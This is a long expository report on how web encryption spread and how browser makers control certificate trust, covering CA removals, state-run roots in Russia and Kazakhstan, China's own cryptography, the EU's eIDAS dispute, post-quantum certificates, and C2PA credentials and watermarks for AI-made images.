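In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page. *The Uncertain Effects of HTTPS Adoption on Access to Information Worldwide* (Meisenzahl and Tilton, 2018) describes how Chrome marked every unencrypted site "Not secure" from 24 July 2018. Browser makers also reserved some new features for sites that switched to encryption, including one that lets a site keep working offline, and Google's search engine ranked encrypted sites very slightly higher.

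Warnings can also hurt the browser maker, which helps explain the timing. In 2014 Firefox loaded fewer than 30% of pages over HTTPS. A warning on every unencrypted page would have appeared on more than 70% of pages, and users would have learned to ignore it or changed browsers. When 98% of pages are encrypted, the same warning appears on one page in 50. The gatekeeper, here the browser maker, could therefore impose a harsher penalty as more sites adopted HTTPS, whereas the simple adoption model treats the penalty p as fixed.

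DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in October, in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, that Chrome now asks all users by default for permission before making an unencrypted connection. In a trial of the setting for public sites, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. To limit the number of warnings, Chrome doesn't warn users repeatedly about sites they visit regularly. The public-site setting also excludes private addresses, such as a home router's, because thousands of networks use the same address and no CA can verify who owns it.

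Few people would have turned on such protection themselves. Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues (2025) report in *The State of https Adoption on the Web* that only about two million users had ever chosen Firefox's own strict setting, and that about a third of them turned it off again.

### The removal of Symantec

DigiNotar was a small CA, but Symantec, which had bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010, was by Mueller's account the world's leading issuer when the browser makers dropped it. Much of the evidence against Symantec came from the public logs. In 2015 they helped Google discover that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission, and in January 2017 an outside researcher found more improper certificates. That year Google set out a plan for Chrome to stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates in stages, ending in October 2018. Symantec objected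 that Google had exaggerated the problem, then sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the top million from 2015 to 2019. Their counts show what happened to Symantec's customers:

| Who issued the site's certificate | Sites in January 2018 | Sites in January 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Symantec and its GeoTrust and Thawte brands | 17,215 | 561 |
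| DigiCert | 7,419 | 20,811 |
| Let's Encrypt | 18,326 | 30,229 |
| No encryption | 30,115 | 20,362 |

Symantec's brands lost 97% of these sites in a year, and encryption kept growing. Removing VeriSign in 2000 might have cut users off from a large share of secure sites, but by 2018 Symantec's customers could switch to other CAs and had more than a year's notice. But Mozilla postponed its own final step in October 2018 because more than 1% of the top million sites had not replaced their certificates.

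### How far encryption has spread

The long Firefox series below is also the source of Let's Encrypt's published statistics. The figures for 2015 and 2019 come from ISRG (2019), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt.

| Date | Browser | Share of page loads over HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Firefox | Under 30% |
| 2015 | Firefox | 39% |
| 2015 | Chrome | 30–45% |
| 2019 | Firefox | Over 80% |
| Around 2020 | Chrome | 95–99% |
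| End of 2024 | Firefox | Over 80% |
| Early 2025 | Firefox, newer measure | 86–97%, by operating system |
| October 2025 | Chrome, public sites only | About 97% to over 99%, by operating system |

Most of the rise came between 2015 and 2020, and the figures from both browsers have changed little since. The older Firefox measure undercounts HTTPS because of how it treats errors and redirects. The newer one includes private addresses, which made up about a tenth of page loads on Linux. Chrome's figure for public sites is therefore the best guide to the web that most people use.

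HTTPS use varies widely between countries. In early 2025, Firefox loaded 98.0% of pages over HTTPS in Denmark, 77.6% in China and 51.2% in Sudan. Japan and South Korea were far behind in 2017, when the median Firefox user there loaded only 37% and 33% of pages over HTTPS, respectively. By 2025, the national figures were 93.8% and 91.2%. The 2017 and 2025 measures differ, but not by enough to explain such a large increase, and an order to American federal agencies probably contributed little to it.

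### Which change mattered most

None of these studies separates the effects. Kerschbaumer and colleagues list free certificates, features limited to encrypted sites and search rankings, among other things, but leave open which combination made the difference. Felt and colleagues credit public demand and the new features for growth among top sites, and Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms for growth among small ones. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. Aas and colleagues, who built Let's Encrypt, credit it with significant growth.

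Let's Encrypt's certificates probably account directly for only a small part of the growth in web encryption. In September 2019 they were used in 3.7% of new encrypted connections in the test version of Firefox, while the share of page loads that were encrypted had risen by more than 40 percentage points since Let's Encrypt launched. Connections and page loads are different units, but the gap is very wide. The big sites that get most of the visits bought their certificates elsewhere.

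The 141,000 long-lived sites show the same pattern. The number without encryption fell from 62,142 in September 2015 to 20,362 in January 2019, so at least 41,780 sites started to encrypt. By then, Let's Encrypt served 30,229 of the 141,000. Even if all of those were new to encryption, at least 11,551 of the sites that started to encrypt must have used another CA. The true number is probably much higher, because Aas and colleagues also report that 75% of the stable, popular sites using Let's Encrypt previously had a certificate from another CA.

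In January 2019, Let's Encrypt's free certificates covered 58% of all domain names that had a working certificate. Most of these were small sites that had never encrypted before. So free certificates probably did most to increase the number of encrypted sites, while browser makers and public concern did more to increase the share of browsing that was encrypted.

These changes also reinforced each other. Google would have found it hard to label a hobbyist's site "Not secure" when a certificate cost $178 a year. Hosting companies switched their customers to HTTPS at different times, so a researcher could estimate at least the effect of the default by comparing sites before and after each switch.

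### DNSSEC, routing certificates and IPv6

In 2010, before Let's Encrypt launched, ICANN used DNSSEC to sign the top of the internet's directory of names. Two years later, engineers published DANE, which let a site put its own key in the signed directory and do without a CA. Hardly any servers adopted DANE, and no major browser supported it. Neither servers nor browsers gained anything from DANE until the other side supported it too. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem by issuing ordinary certificates that existing browsers accepted.

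According to Mueller's figures, 4.7% of second-level names used DNSSEC in 2025, and that share was growing by 8% a year. At that rate, it would take about 31 years to reach 50%.

Internet routing has a similar weakness. Networks announce which addresses they can deliver traffic to, and the original system has no way to verify these announcements. A network can announce somebody else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, and receive their traffic. Under RPKI, the five regional registries that hand out addresses also issue certificates for them. The holder of a block of addresses signs a statement naming the network that may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that contradict the statement. Bucknall and colleagues report that RPKI only recently reached 50% coverage. IPv6, the newer addressing system, is also at about half.

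Nobody has pushed these systems the way browser makers pushed HTTPS, and it isn't clear who could. A network that refused every route without a signed statement would cut its own customers off from much of the internet. Networks therefore generally accept unsigned routes and reject only those that contradict a signed statement. Bob faced the same choice with unsigned email.

The percentages can't be ranked against one another, because they count different things:

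| System | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | About 97% to over 99% | Pages that Chrome loads from public sites |
| DNSSEC | 4.7% | Second-level domain names, whether or not anybody visits them |
| RPKI | About 50% | Routes covered by a signed statement |
| IPv6 | About 50% | Internet users |

Measured adoption can vary widely depending on which sites or servers are counted. In February 2017 HTTPS was available on 87% of the 100 most popular sites, 40% of the top million and 10% of all servers that answered a scan of IPv4, the older address system. The 4.7% figure for DNSSEC is most comparable to that 10%. A fairer comparison uses the top million sites, where DNSSEC had reached 12.6% by 2025, well below the 40% for HTTPS eight years earlier. IPv6 is a different case because its main purpose is to supply more addresses.

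### Certificates that last 47 days

Browser makers are now using their power to shorten the life of every certificate. Under a schedule that the CA/Browser Forum approved in April 2025, the maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Shorter lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a site's stolen private key, which works until the certificate expires or the CA cancels it. Some software never checks for cancellations.

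Shorter lifetimes make renewal by hand impractical. Suppose a company has 100 certificates and each renewal takes an hour. The work takes about 92 hours a year if certificates last 398 days, and about 777 hours, or nearly five months of full-time work, if they last 47 days. Web servers can mostly automate the job, but older office equipment and specialised devices often can't, and their owners will have to replace them or find a workaround.

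No CA voted against the schedule in 2025. In 2019, CAs had voted down a proposal to cut the maximum certificate lifetime to 398 days, and Apple imposed the limit anyway by making Safari reject new certificates that lasted longer. The security argument may have persuaded the CAs in 2025, but they also knew that a browser maker could impose shorter lifetimes even if they voted no.

### The switch to quantum-resistant cryptography

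A large enough quantum computer could work out a site's private key from its public key, so cryptographers have developed replacement algorithms that should resist this attack. A more immediate reason to switch came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American quantum-resistant standards were unaffected. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

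Replacing the encryption is the easier part. A browser and a server can agree on a key without involving a CA, and they can combine a conventional method with a quantum-resistant one so that an attacker has to break both. The replacement is also urgent, because an attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it years later.

Certificates are harder because CAs, logs, browsers and sites all have to change, and the new signatures are large. The smallest signature in the main American standard takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common type today, and every connection needs several. Browser makers plan to use Merkle Tree Certificates, which work much like the public logs. A CA arranges a large batch of certificates in a tree of fingerprints and signs only the top one. If the browser already has the top fingerprint, the site only has to prove that its certificate is in the tree. In a batch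 of about a million, the proof takes 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Most major browser makers have announced support, though China has its own cryptographic standards.

Two days before the joint statement, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting CA keys of the widely used P-256 type from 15 March 2027, citing "increased urgency". It is not publicly known whether the unpublished weaknesses affect P-256. The recommended replacements are stronger keys of conventional types, so this interim step provides more time but does not itself make certificates quantum-resistant. Google expects CAs to begin offering Merkle Tree Certificates very early in 2027.

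Sites that depend on a P-256 CA have 102 days from the announcement to get a new certificate, far less than Symantec's customers had. Visitors to any site that misses the deadline will see a full-page warning. If a large bank or government portal misses it, Google will have to decide whether to show the warning or postpone it, as Mozilla did in 2018.

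## Rival states inside shared trust systems since 2014

Google's March 2027 deadline for P-256 keys applies equally to banks in Moscow, Shanghai and New York, and neither the Russian nor the Chinese government has a vote on it. A government that depends on a rival's firms in this way can stay in the shared system and seek influence there, or it can be shut out because its own companies broke the rules or another government imposed sanctions. It can also build a substitute or try to take control of the list of trusted CAs. All four have happened since 2014, and for some governments two have happened at once.

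### Hubs that can watch or cut off

*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the best-known account of the risk. Network effects tend to concentrate global networks around a few hubs. A government with legal power over a hub, and the domestic institutions to use that power, can monitor what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman tested the idea on the internet and on SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging service that banks use for international payments. They also pointed out that overusing this power gives other governments a reason to build alternatives, whether they have been cut off themselves or have seen it happen to someone else.

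Building an alternative is different from leaving, though. Suppose a shared system is worth 100 a year to a country. A homemade one is worth 40, because few foreigners accept it, and keeping it ready costs 4. All of these numbers are invented. If q is the chance of exclusion, the choices look like this:

| Choice | Expected value | If q = 5% | If q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, no backup | 100(1 − q) | 95 | 50 |
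| Stay, with a backup | 100(1 − q) + 40q − 4 | 93 | 66 |
| Leave and use the homemade system | 40 − 4 | 36 | 36 |

The backup is worth having once the chance of exclusion exceeds 10%, but staying in the shared system with a backup is always at least as good as leaving. That could change if the shared system lets a rival spy on its users, or if the backup works only when people use it every day.

### China stays in

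China's websites still rely heavily on American certificates. Mueller took .cn domains from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and connected to a sample of them between September and December 2025. The connections went through a proxy server in Beijing, in case sites show visitors inside China a different certificate. Mueller tried the handshake, the opening exchange in which a server presents its certificate, once per site and waited up to ten seconds for a response.

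Foreign issuers dominated, but this count of sites gives an abandoned blog the same weight as a bank. It also leaves out the many Chinese companies that use .com addresses, and it can miss certificates because a site may have several and a handshake shows only one. Cloudflare Radar, which publishes certificate records, lists certificates for a single Tencent domain from both DigiCert, an American CA, and TrustAsia, a Chinese one.

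*Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (Azevedo, Scheid and colleagues, 2025) looked at popular sites instead, using Chrome's list of the million most visited. American CAs issued 77.8% of the certificates for sites in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and 75.9% of those for sites in the European Union. Rivalry with the United States seems to have made little difference to where sites got their certificates. China had the highest share issued by domestic CAs of the five countries, at 23.2%, compared with 3.5% in Brazil and 0.24% in Russia. But the published totals imply that the sample included at most about 3,100 Chinese sites, and a list compiled from Chrome users may be a poor guide to a country with popular browsers of its own.

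This dependence gives American firms little power to watch Chinese traffic. A CA signs a site's public key and never needs the private one, so an American issuer can't read a Chinese site's traffic. It could issue a false certificate, but somebody would also have to intercept the connection, and the public logs might expose the attempt. The issuer's main power is to refuse a renewal or cancel a certificate.

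Chinese CAs still answer to American browser makers. In October 2025 the Chinese CA SHECA received a complaint about interfaces it used to issue certificates. According to Mozilla Bugzilla's *SHECA* (2025), the public record of the incident, the CA took three non-compliant interfaces offline within a week and promised to revoke the certificates involved. Huawei controls its own root store, but it requires CAs to pass an annual audit and accepts WebTrust, an audit scheme that North American accountants developed and other root stores also use.

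UnionPay, the card network that Chinese banks set up in 2002 with the central bank's approval, became a co-owner of EMVCo in 2013. EMVCo maintains the EMV chip specifications for payment cards, and UnionPay has the same standing there as Visa and Mastercard. The shared chip standard let UnionPay's cards work abroad without giving Visa a share of the Chinese market. China had kept foreign networks out of most domestic payments in its own currency. A World Trade Organization panel ruled against parts of that policy in 2012, but American Express did not get a licence to process such payments until 2020. By then UnionPay, protected from most foreign competition at home, had grown very large.

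China has less influence over aircraft certification. Its airliner, the C919, received a Chinese certificate in September 2022 and began carrying passengers the following May, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must validate it before European airlines can register it. In April 2025 EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, said that this would take another three to six years, or until 2028 at the earliest. Chinese suspicion is understandable because the delay benefits Airbus, but EASA also became stricter with Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, and it has far less experience with COMAC, the C919's maker.

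The C919 depends on foreign engines as well as foreign validation. A joint venture between America's GE and France's Safran makes the engines, and the US government suspended their export licences in May 2025 during a trade dispute, then restored them in July. Also in 2025, Vietnam changed its rules to accept aircraft designs certified by China, so COMAC can sell to some neighbours while it waits for European validation.

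### CNNIC and WoSign

Browser makers have expelled two Chinese CAs, both for misconduct. CNNIC, the state-linked organisation that runs the .cn domain, gave the Egyptian company MCS Holdings an intermediate certificate that let it issue trusted certificates for any website. MCS installed it in a device that inspected its staff's encrypted traffic, and the device generated false certificates for Google's domains. Google noticed in March 2015, and within two weeks Google and Mozilla had announced that their browsers would reject new CNNIC certificates but give existing customers time to move. CNNIC called Google's decision unacceptable.

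WoSign's offences were more deliberate. Mozilla found in 2016 that WoSign had backdated certificates to get round a ban on an obsolete signature method and had concealed its purchase of StartCom, an Israeli CA. WoSign had also issued a certificate for the whole of github.com to a customer who controlled only one subdomain. Mozilla, Apple and Google withdrew their trust in WoSign.

One of WoSign's defences was that Chinese law required it, as a licensed CA, to help domestic browsers test certificates that used SM2, a Chinese signature algorithm. It had issued these test certificates under a root that browsers worldwide trusted. Mozilla replied that there were plenty of ways to test without a public root, and doubted that Chinese law required one. A CA could face incompatible orders from its government and from browser makers, but this case is a weak example because WoSign later moved its tests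 off the public roots.

An earlier French case gives some reason to think nationality affected the punishment. In 2013 an intermediate CA under ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, produced false certificates for Google's domains, also to inspect traffic on a private network. Google continued to trust the agency's certificates for French domains, a milder penalty than CNNIC's. But browser makers later removed Symantec, an American company and a much larger issuer, and in 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another American firm. The record fits a policy of punishing bad conduct, with some discretion over the severity. No government ordered the removal of CNNIC or WoSign, so neither case is good evidence of a state weaponising a hub.

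### Russia loses three systems

Sanctions are much better evidence. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it lost access to parts of all three trust systems, and the results differed greatly from one system to another.

| System | What Russia lost | What replaced it | Where the replacement works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Visa and Mastercard | The Mir card and a national processing system | Throughout Russia and in a few other countries |
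| Aviation | Foreign registration, leases and parts | Russian registration and certificates | Inside Russia and where other governments accept them |
| Web certificates | Most commercial CAs, for sanctioned organisations or for the whole country | A state root | In browsers and apps that include it, or on devices where the user installs it |

Cards were the easiest to replace because Russia had eight years' warning. In March 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks under American sanctions. In response, Russia created a national processing company, NSPK, and from 2015 required the foreign networks to send domestic payments through it. NSPK issued the first Mir cards that December, with chips compatible with EMV. The government then moved public employees and pensioners onto Mir, which gave the backup system the daily use it needed.

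After Visa and Mastercard suspended all their Russian business in March 2022, Russians could still use cards with the Visa or Mastercard logo inside Russia, but those cards stopped working abroad. Sanctions at that point covered particular banks, so the networks went further than the law required.

Mir had limited success outside Russia. In September 2022 the US Treasury warned foreign banks that new agreements with NSPK, which operates Mir, could expose them to sanctions, and the largest Turkish banks soon stopped accepting Mir. Some Russian banks had hoped UnionPay would replace Visa abroad, but it reportedly refused to deal with the sanctioned ones. The United States could therefore limit a substitute network's reach without owning any part of it. It sanctioned NSPK itself in February 2024.

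Aviation was harder. Foreign companies were leasing more than 400 airliners to Russian airlines, many of them on Bermuda's register. EU sanctions gave European lessors until 28 March 2022 to end their leases. On 12 March, Bermuda suspended the airworthiness certificates of the Russian-operated aircraft on its register because it could no longer supervise them properly. Two days later, a Russian law let airlines keep the leased aircraft and register them in Russia. The Chicago Convention does not allow an aircraft to be validly registered in two countries at once.

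In April 2022 the EU added 21 Russian airlines to its aviation safety blacklist, and the FAA downgraded Russia's safety rating to Category 2. Member states voted Russia off ICAO's governing council that October. Russia's domestic flights continued because it controls its own airspace and issues its own certificates. The treaty's rules still had some force abroad. China reportedly refused entry to aircraft that remained on a foreign register. The lessors claimed on their insurance, and in June 2025 a London court awarded them roughly $4.5 billion.

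### Russia's root certificate

The certificate cut-off began in 2022 but became severe only in 2026. The digital-rights group EFF reported in March 2022 that the CAs DigiCert and Sectigo had largely stopped serving Russian sites and that CAs had revoked Russian banks' certificates. DigiCert's *Latest News In PKI* (2022) confirms that the company had not renewed certificates for .ru sites. By contrast, ICANN and the European address registry RIPE rejected Ukraine's requests to withdraw Russia's domains and internet addresses.

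Russia's digital ministry created its own root that month. Chrome, Safari, Edge and Firefox did not accept it, so hardly any sites used its certificates. IPinfo's *GlobalSign is Revoking SSL Certificates for Russian Websites* (2026) examined about 165,000 .ru domains in June 2026 and found 17 using the state root and 74% using Let's Encrypt. The sample included only domains with valid certificates, so it may have missed some that use the state root if IPinfo judged validity by the usual root stores, but the number would still be tiny.

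Many larger organisations had gone to GlobalSign, a Japanese-owned CA based in Belgium. *Where .ru?* (Jonker, Akiwate and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Russian registrar RU-CENTER had recommended GlobalSign to customers in sanctioned sectors. By June 2026 GlobalSign covered 13.4% of the .ru sites in IPinfo's data, compared with about 1% of sites worldwide. That month it began revoking certificates. IPinfo attributes the decision to new CA/Browser Forum rules on sanctions, while TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* (2026) points to American and EU sanctions. GlobalSign, as a Belgian company, would have to follow EU law regardless of the forum's rules.

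Seven large Russian banks, including Sber and VTB, were using certificates from China's TrustAsia at the end of July. Within days they had moved at least some of their sites to the state root, according to Mediazona's *HTTPState* (2026). A Chinese CA offered limited independence anyway, because its certificates work in Chrome only as long as Google trusts them. In November RU-CENTER warned that dozens more sanctioned organisations could lose their GlobalSign certificates, according to Kommersant's *У российских сайтов вновь начали отзывать сертификаты безопасности* (2026).

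The cut-off is still selective. Let's Encrypt said in 2026 that American sanctions law has exemptions for internet communication, and that it serves non-governmental users in sanctioned countries wherever those exemptions apply. But it does block individual organisations. In a public support thread, *Try to debug certificate issue for max.ru*, it confirmed that it had stopped issuing certificates to the Russian messaging service Max because it concluded that a sanctioned entity ultimately controlled the domain. It would not revoke Max's existing certificates without direction from the US Treasury, since ending a service can itself count as a transaction with a sanctioned party.

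The change is awkward for a bank's customers. Meduza's *It's safe and it won't affect your device* (2026) reports that the ministry urged people to install the state certificate after journalists found that some Russian sites no longer opened properly in Chrome, Safari or Edge. Yandex Browser, a Russian product, already includes the certificate, as do many phone apps. In *Beyond OS Trust Stores*, Tolley, Morse and Crandall (2026) unpacked 1,394 apps from RuStore, Russia's alternative to Google's app store, and found the state root or its subordinate certificate in 399 (28.6%). Among the 100 most popular apps, those with either certificate accounted for 81.4% of downloads.

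The same certificate file turned up under the same name in 81 apps, so developers may have inherited it from shared software components without choosing it. An app that contains a certificate doesn't necessarily rely on it, and the study did not test the apps while they were running. But Russia seems to have found a way to spread its root without a browser maker's consent or any action by the user.

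Critics worried about surveillance from the start. GreatFire's *Well-intentioned decisions have just made it easier for Putin to control* argued that foreign CAs had helped the Russian state by refusing to serve Russian sites. This is a serious objection to such sanctions, because a government that controls both a trusted root and the local network can impersonate any site. Yandex said in 2022 that its browser would accept the state root only for a published list of sites, which would limit the danger in that browser as long as Yandex keeps to that policy.

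### China's own cryptography

China has stayed in the global certificate system but developed its own cryptographic algorithms for signatures (SM2), hashing (SM3) and encryption (SM4). Its regulations require them in many government and other important systems. One reason is the fear of hidden weaknesses in American standards. After the Snowden disclosures in 2013, NIST withdrew its recommendation of a random number generator that the National Security Agency was widely suspected of having backdoored.

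Western browsers don't accept certificates based on China's SM2 algorithm, so sites that must use SM2 also install an ordinary international certificate. ZoTrus' *Research report on the ability of China CAs to issue publicly trusted* (2024) describes this arrangement. When a browser connects, it lists the algorithms it supports, and the server picks the matching certificate. ZoTrus sells such products, which explains why it calls the requirement a golden opportunity for Chinese CAs, but its technical description is correct. Russia's banks can't do this as easily because the state root that the apps carry uses the conventional RSA algorithm. Browsers list RSA whether or not they trust the Russian root, so the server can't tell which certificate to send.

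The Chinese system also copies the design of the international one it might someday replace. ZoTrus notes that China's standard for public certificate logs follows the international standard but uses SM2 signatures instead of foreign ones. Likewise, in February 2025 China's Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited researchers worldwide to propose new quantum-resistant algorithms, much as NIST had in 2016. Separate standards will cost foreign companies more, since software sold in both markets may have to support both. They also make it less likely that one mathematical discovery will break everyone's encryption at once.

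### Kazakhstan tries to intercept traffic

Kazakhstan asked Mozilla to include its government root in Firefox in 2015, without success. In July 2019 internet providers in the capital told customers to install a government certificate themselves. Interception then worked like this:

1. A user tried to open Facebook, and equipment on the provider's network answered in its place.
2. The equipment presented a newly made certificate for Facebook's domain, signed with the government's key.
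3. A browser on which the user had installed the government root accepted it and encrypted the user's messages to the equipment.
4. The equipment decrypted the messages, could record or change them, and passed them to Facebook over a second encrypted connection.

Researchers at the University of Michigan found that Kazakhstan's system targeted 37 domains, mostly social networks and messaging services. The government stopped after about three weeks and called the episode a test. On 21 August 2019, Google, Apple and Mozilla blocked the government's root certificate, even on devices whose owners had installed it. Browsers normally accept root certificates that users add, since many employers rely on them to inspect office traffic. Kazakhstan tried again in December 2020 with a new certificate, and the browser makers blocked that too.

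Open Technology Fund's *The Threat of State-Level Surveillance Using HTTPS Interception* (2025) calls this kind of attack "low probability, high impact." The probability depends partly on whether the country has alternatives to American software. People in Kazakhstan mostly used American browsers, so three companies could defeat the plan with a software update. Those companies have less power over Yandex Browser or an app from RuStore.

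### The EU's dispute with browser makers

The EU has tried to change the root stores by law. In 2014 it created qualified website certificates, which state who legally owns a site and come only from issuers that a member state supervises. Browser makers ignored them, and in 2019 Chrome and Firefox stopped displaying a company's verified name prominently in the address bar. In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise the qualified certificates and show the owner's identity.

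The Commission had a reasonable case. An ordinary certificate doesn't tell a shopper who runs a site. Qualified issuers undergo regular audits, answer to a public authority and are liable for damage they cause through negligence. A handful of American companies decide which European CAs can do business, and Europeans have no vote over those companies and few ways to appeal their decisions.

Browser makers and hundreds of security researchers objected that the draft would stop browsers from rejecting a government-approved issuer or setting stricter rules for it. One careless or compromised issuer in any of 27 countries could then endanger every site on the web. DigiNotar supported their objection, because it had been under Dutch government supervision when the intruder broke in. If browser makers had been forced to wait for a slower legal process before rejecting it, Iranian users could have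 been exposed for longer. Google's researchers had also found that people rarely noticed the company names in the address bar, which weakens the claim that displaying an owner's identity protects users.

EFF listed the EU's proposal alongside Russia's root certificate and Kazakhstan's interception of web traffic as an attempt to create borders within the internet. The comparison is unfair to the EU, given its motives and its courts, but a browser that trusts a government's root accepts certificates issued under it whatever that government's intentions.

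The final law, adopted in 2024, is a compromise. Browsers must recognise the qualified certificates and display the identity in them. They may act against a certificate over well-founded security concerns, but they must notify the authorities, who can order them to restore it. According to the law's preamble, browsers remain free to secure domains and encryption as they think best. A site can satisfy both sides by using an ordinary certificate for its encrypted connection and a separate qualified one to identify its owner. A bad issuer of qualified certificates could then mislead people about who owns a site but could not decrypt their traffic.

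### How well the theory fits

Farrell and Newman's theory explains Russia's card system best. The United States used a chokepoint in 2014, Russia built an alternative, and the second cut-off in 2022 did much less damage inside Russia. The theory fits certificates less well, because Russia could have created a state root after 2014 too but waited until CAs began refusing its banks. Almost nobody used that root for four years, since Let's Encrypt was free and worked in every browser. A warning was enough for the government to build an alternative, but site owners switched only when they lost access themselves.

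The theory also understates how much the organizations running these systems decide for themselves. Visa and Mastercard did more than sanctions required, ICANN and RIPE did less than Ukraine wanted, and browser makers expelled CNNIC without an order from the US government. The EU, meanwhile, sought power over root stores even though nobody had cut it off.

The certificate system gives its American hubs little information they could use for surveillance. The governments that gained or sought the power to read traffic did so by adding their own root certificates, and they could watch mainly their own citizens.

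## Labels and signatures on AI-made content since 2019

Content provenance was an early attempt to apply the web's certificate model to a problem that AI made worse. Adobe started the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 to attach a checkable history to pictures, and the BBC and Microsoft ran a similar project for news. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) drew on both. AgentWiki lists the coalition's February 2021 founders as Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo verification company Truepic. Their engineers reused the X.509 certificate format and the idea of a list of trusted signers, but no widely used software blocks unsigned pictures.

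### How a picture gets its signature

C2PA calls its signed record a Content Credential. C2PA (2025) describes three parts: assertions, which are statements about the file; a claim, which ties the assertions together; and a signature over the claim. Two assertions are required. One lists actions such as "created" or "edited", and the other, called the hard binding, contains a fingerprint of the file's data.

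Suppose a photographer takes a picture for a newspaper, and an editor replaces the sky with one from an AI generator.

1. The camera fingerprints the picture, records that it created it, and signs the claim with a private key. An AI generator does the same for the sky, stating that AI made it.
2. The editing program checks both credentials and records the results. It lists the photograph and the sky as "ingredients" of the new picture, adds its own edits, fingerprints the finished file and signs again. It can also include the prompt that produced the sky.
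3. A time-stamping authority, another trusted signer, confirms when the credential existed. Without a time stamp, the credential becomes invalid when the signing certificate expires.
4. A reader's software recomputes the fingerprint, then checks the signature and the chain of certificates as a browser would, ending at a CA on C2PA's Trust List. If someone has changed a single pixel since step 2, the fingerprints won't match.

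The Trust List serves the same purpose as a browser's root store. C2PA runs the list, and a CA joins by meeting C2PA's certificate policy. C2PA's conformance programme, which opened in mid-2025, also vets the products that create and read credentials. Their makers sign a legal agreement and supply evidence of conformance, and the CA records the product's security level in its certificate. This is stricter than the web's system, which is justified because people who receive a picture cannot test whether a camera really took it, whereas a CA can test whether someone controls a domain.

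An older interim list stopped accepting entries on 1 January 2026, according to C2PA. SoftwareSeni's *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026* (2026) describes the new programme as still in early enrolment. Vetting matters because cameras can sign false content. In September 2025, a photographer used a Nikon Z6 III's multiple-exposure mode to sign a picture the camera had not taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued.

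### Why the designers add a watermark

A credential is usually stored in a file's metadata, the descriptive data that accompanies the picture. A screenshot does not copy this metadata, and most software that compresses pictures for the web removes it. An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the picture itself that software can detect, and it often survives screenshots and compression.

Google's watermark, SynthID, marks a picture as AI-made. A C2PA watermark instead holds an identifier, which the reader's software uses to find a copy of the lost credential in an online store. If there is no watermark, the software can search by the picture's general appearance, but C2PA recommends that a person review the matches because they may be wrong.

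A signature can cover a long and detailed history and is very hard to forge, but anyone can delete it. A watermark is harder to remove, but it holds little information and its detection is probabilistic.

### Wide membership, few signed pictures

AI companies have adopted the standard fastest. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) examined the output of ten popular AI tools in September 2026 and found verifiable C2PA credentials from six: Adobe, CapCut, Gemini, Grok, OpenAI and Runway. Files from Gemini, OpenAI and Runway also carried Google's SynthID watermark, so some of Google's competitors now use it.

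Leica sold the first consumer camera with C2PA signing in October 2023. Google's Pixel 10 phone signs every photo, according to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026). According to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026), C2PA had more than 300 members by September 2025, and TikTok joined its steering committee in July 2026.

Membership is weak evidence of use, though. *C2PA content credentials*, a tracker run by the news industry standards body IPTC, found credentials in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) at the start of July 2026. The sample is small and can't represent the whole web, but the true share would have to be more than 200 times higher to reach half.

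### What platforms do with the marks

Social media platforms decide whether most people see a mark. The news site Indicator published 516 test posts on five platforms in October 2025 and found that the platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content. In March 2026 Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from their ten tools on 21 September 2026 and checked for labels a day later.

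| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |

The samples are small and were made with different tools, so most differences between the columns mean little. Instagram's improvement is probably real, because in September Instagram labelled all five files from the three companies whose tools Indicator had used.

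Credentials seem to make labelling more likely. Platforms labelled 28 of 38 uploads (74%) from the six tools with verifiable C2PA credentials, compared with 8 of 21 (38%) from the other four. But neither TikTok nor YouTube labelled the OpenAI files, although both say they read C2PA metadata. TikTok had joined the steering committee only two months earlier. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to implement the standard and "simply need the will to prioritize it".

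Platforms also remove marks after reading them. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the original marks were gone, except for those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could still detect. Only TikTok consistently added a signal to the downloaded file. A labelled video saved from another platform and reposted elsewhere would usually carry much less evidence of where it came from.

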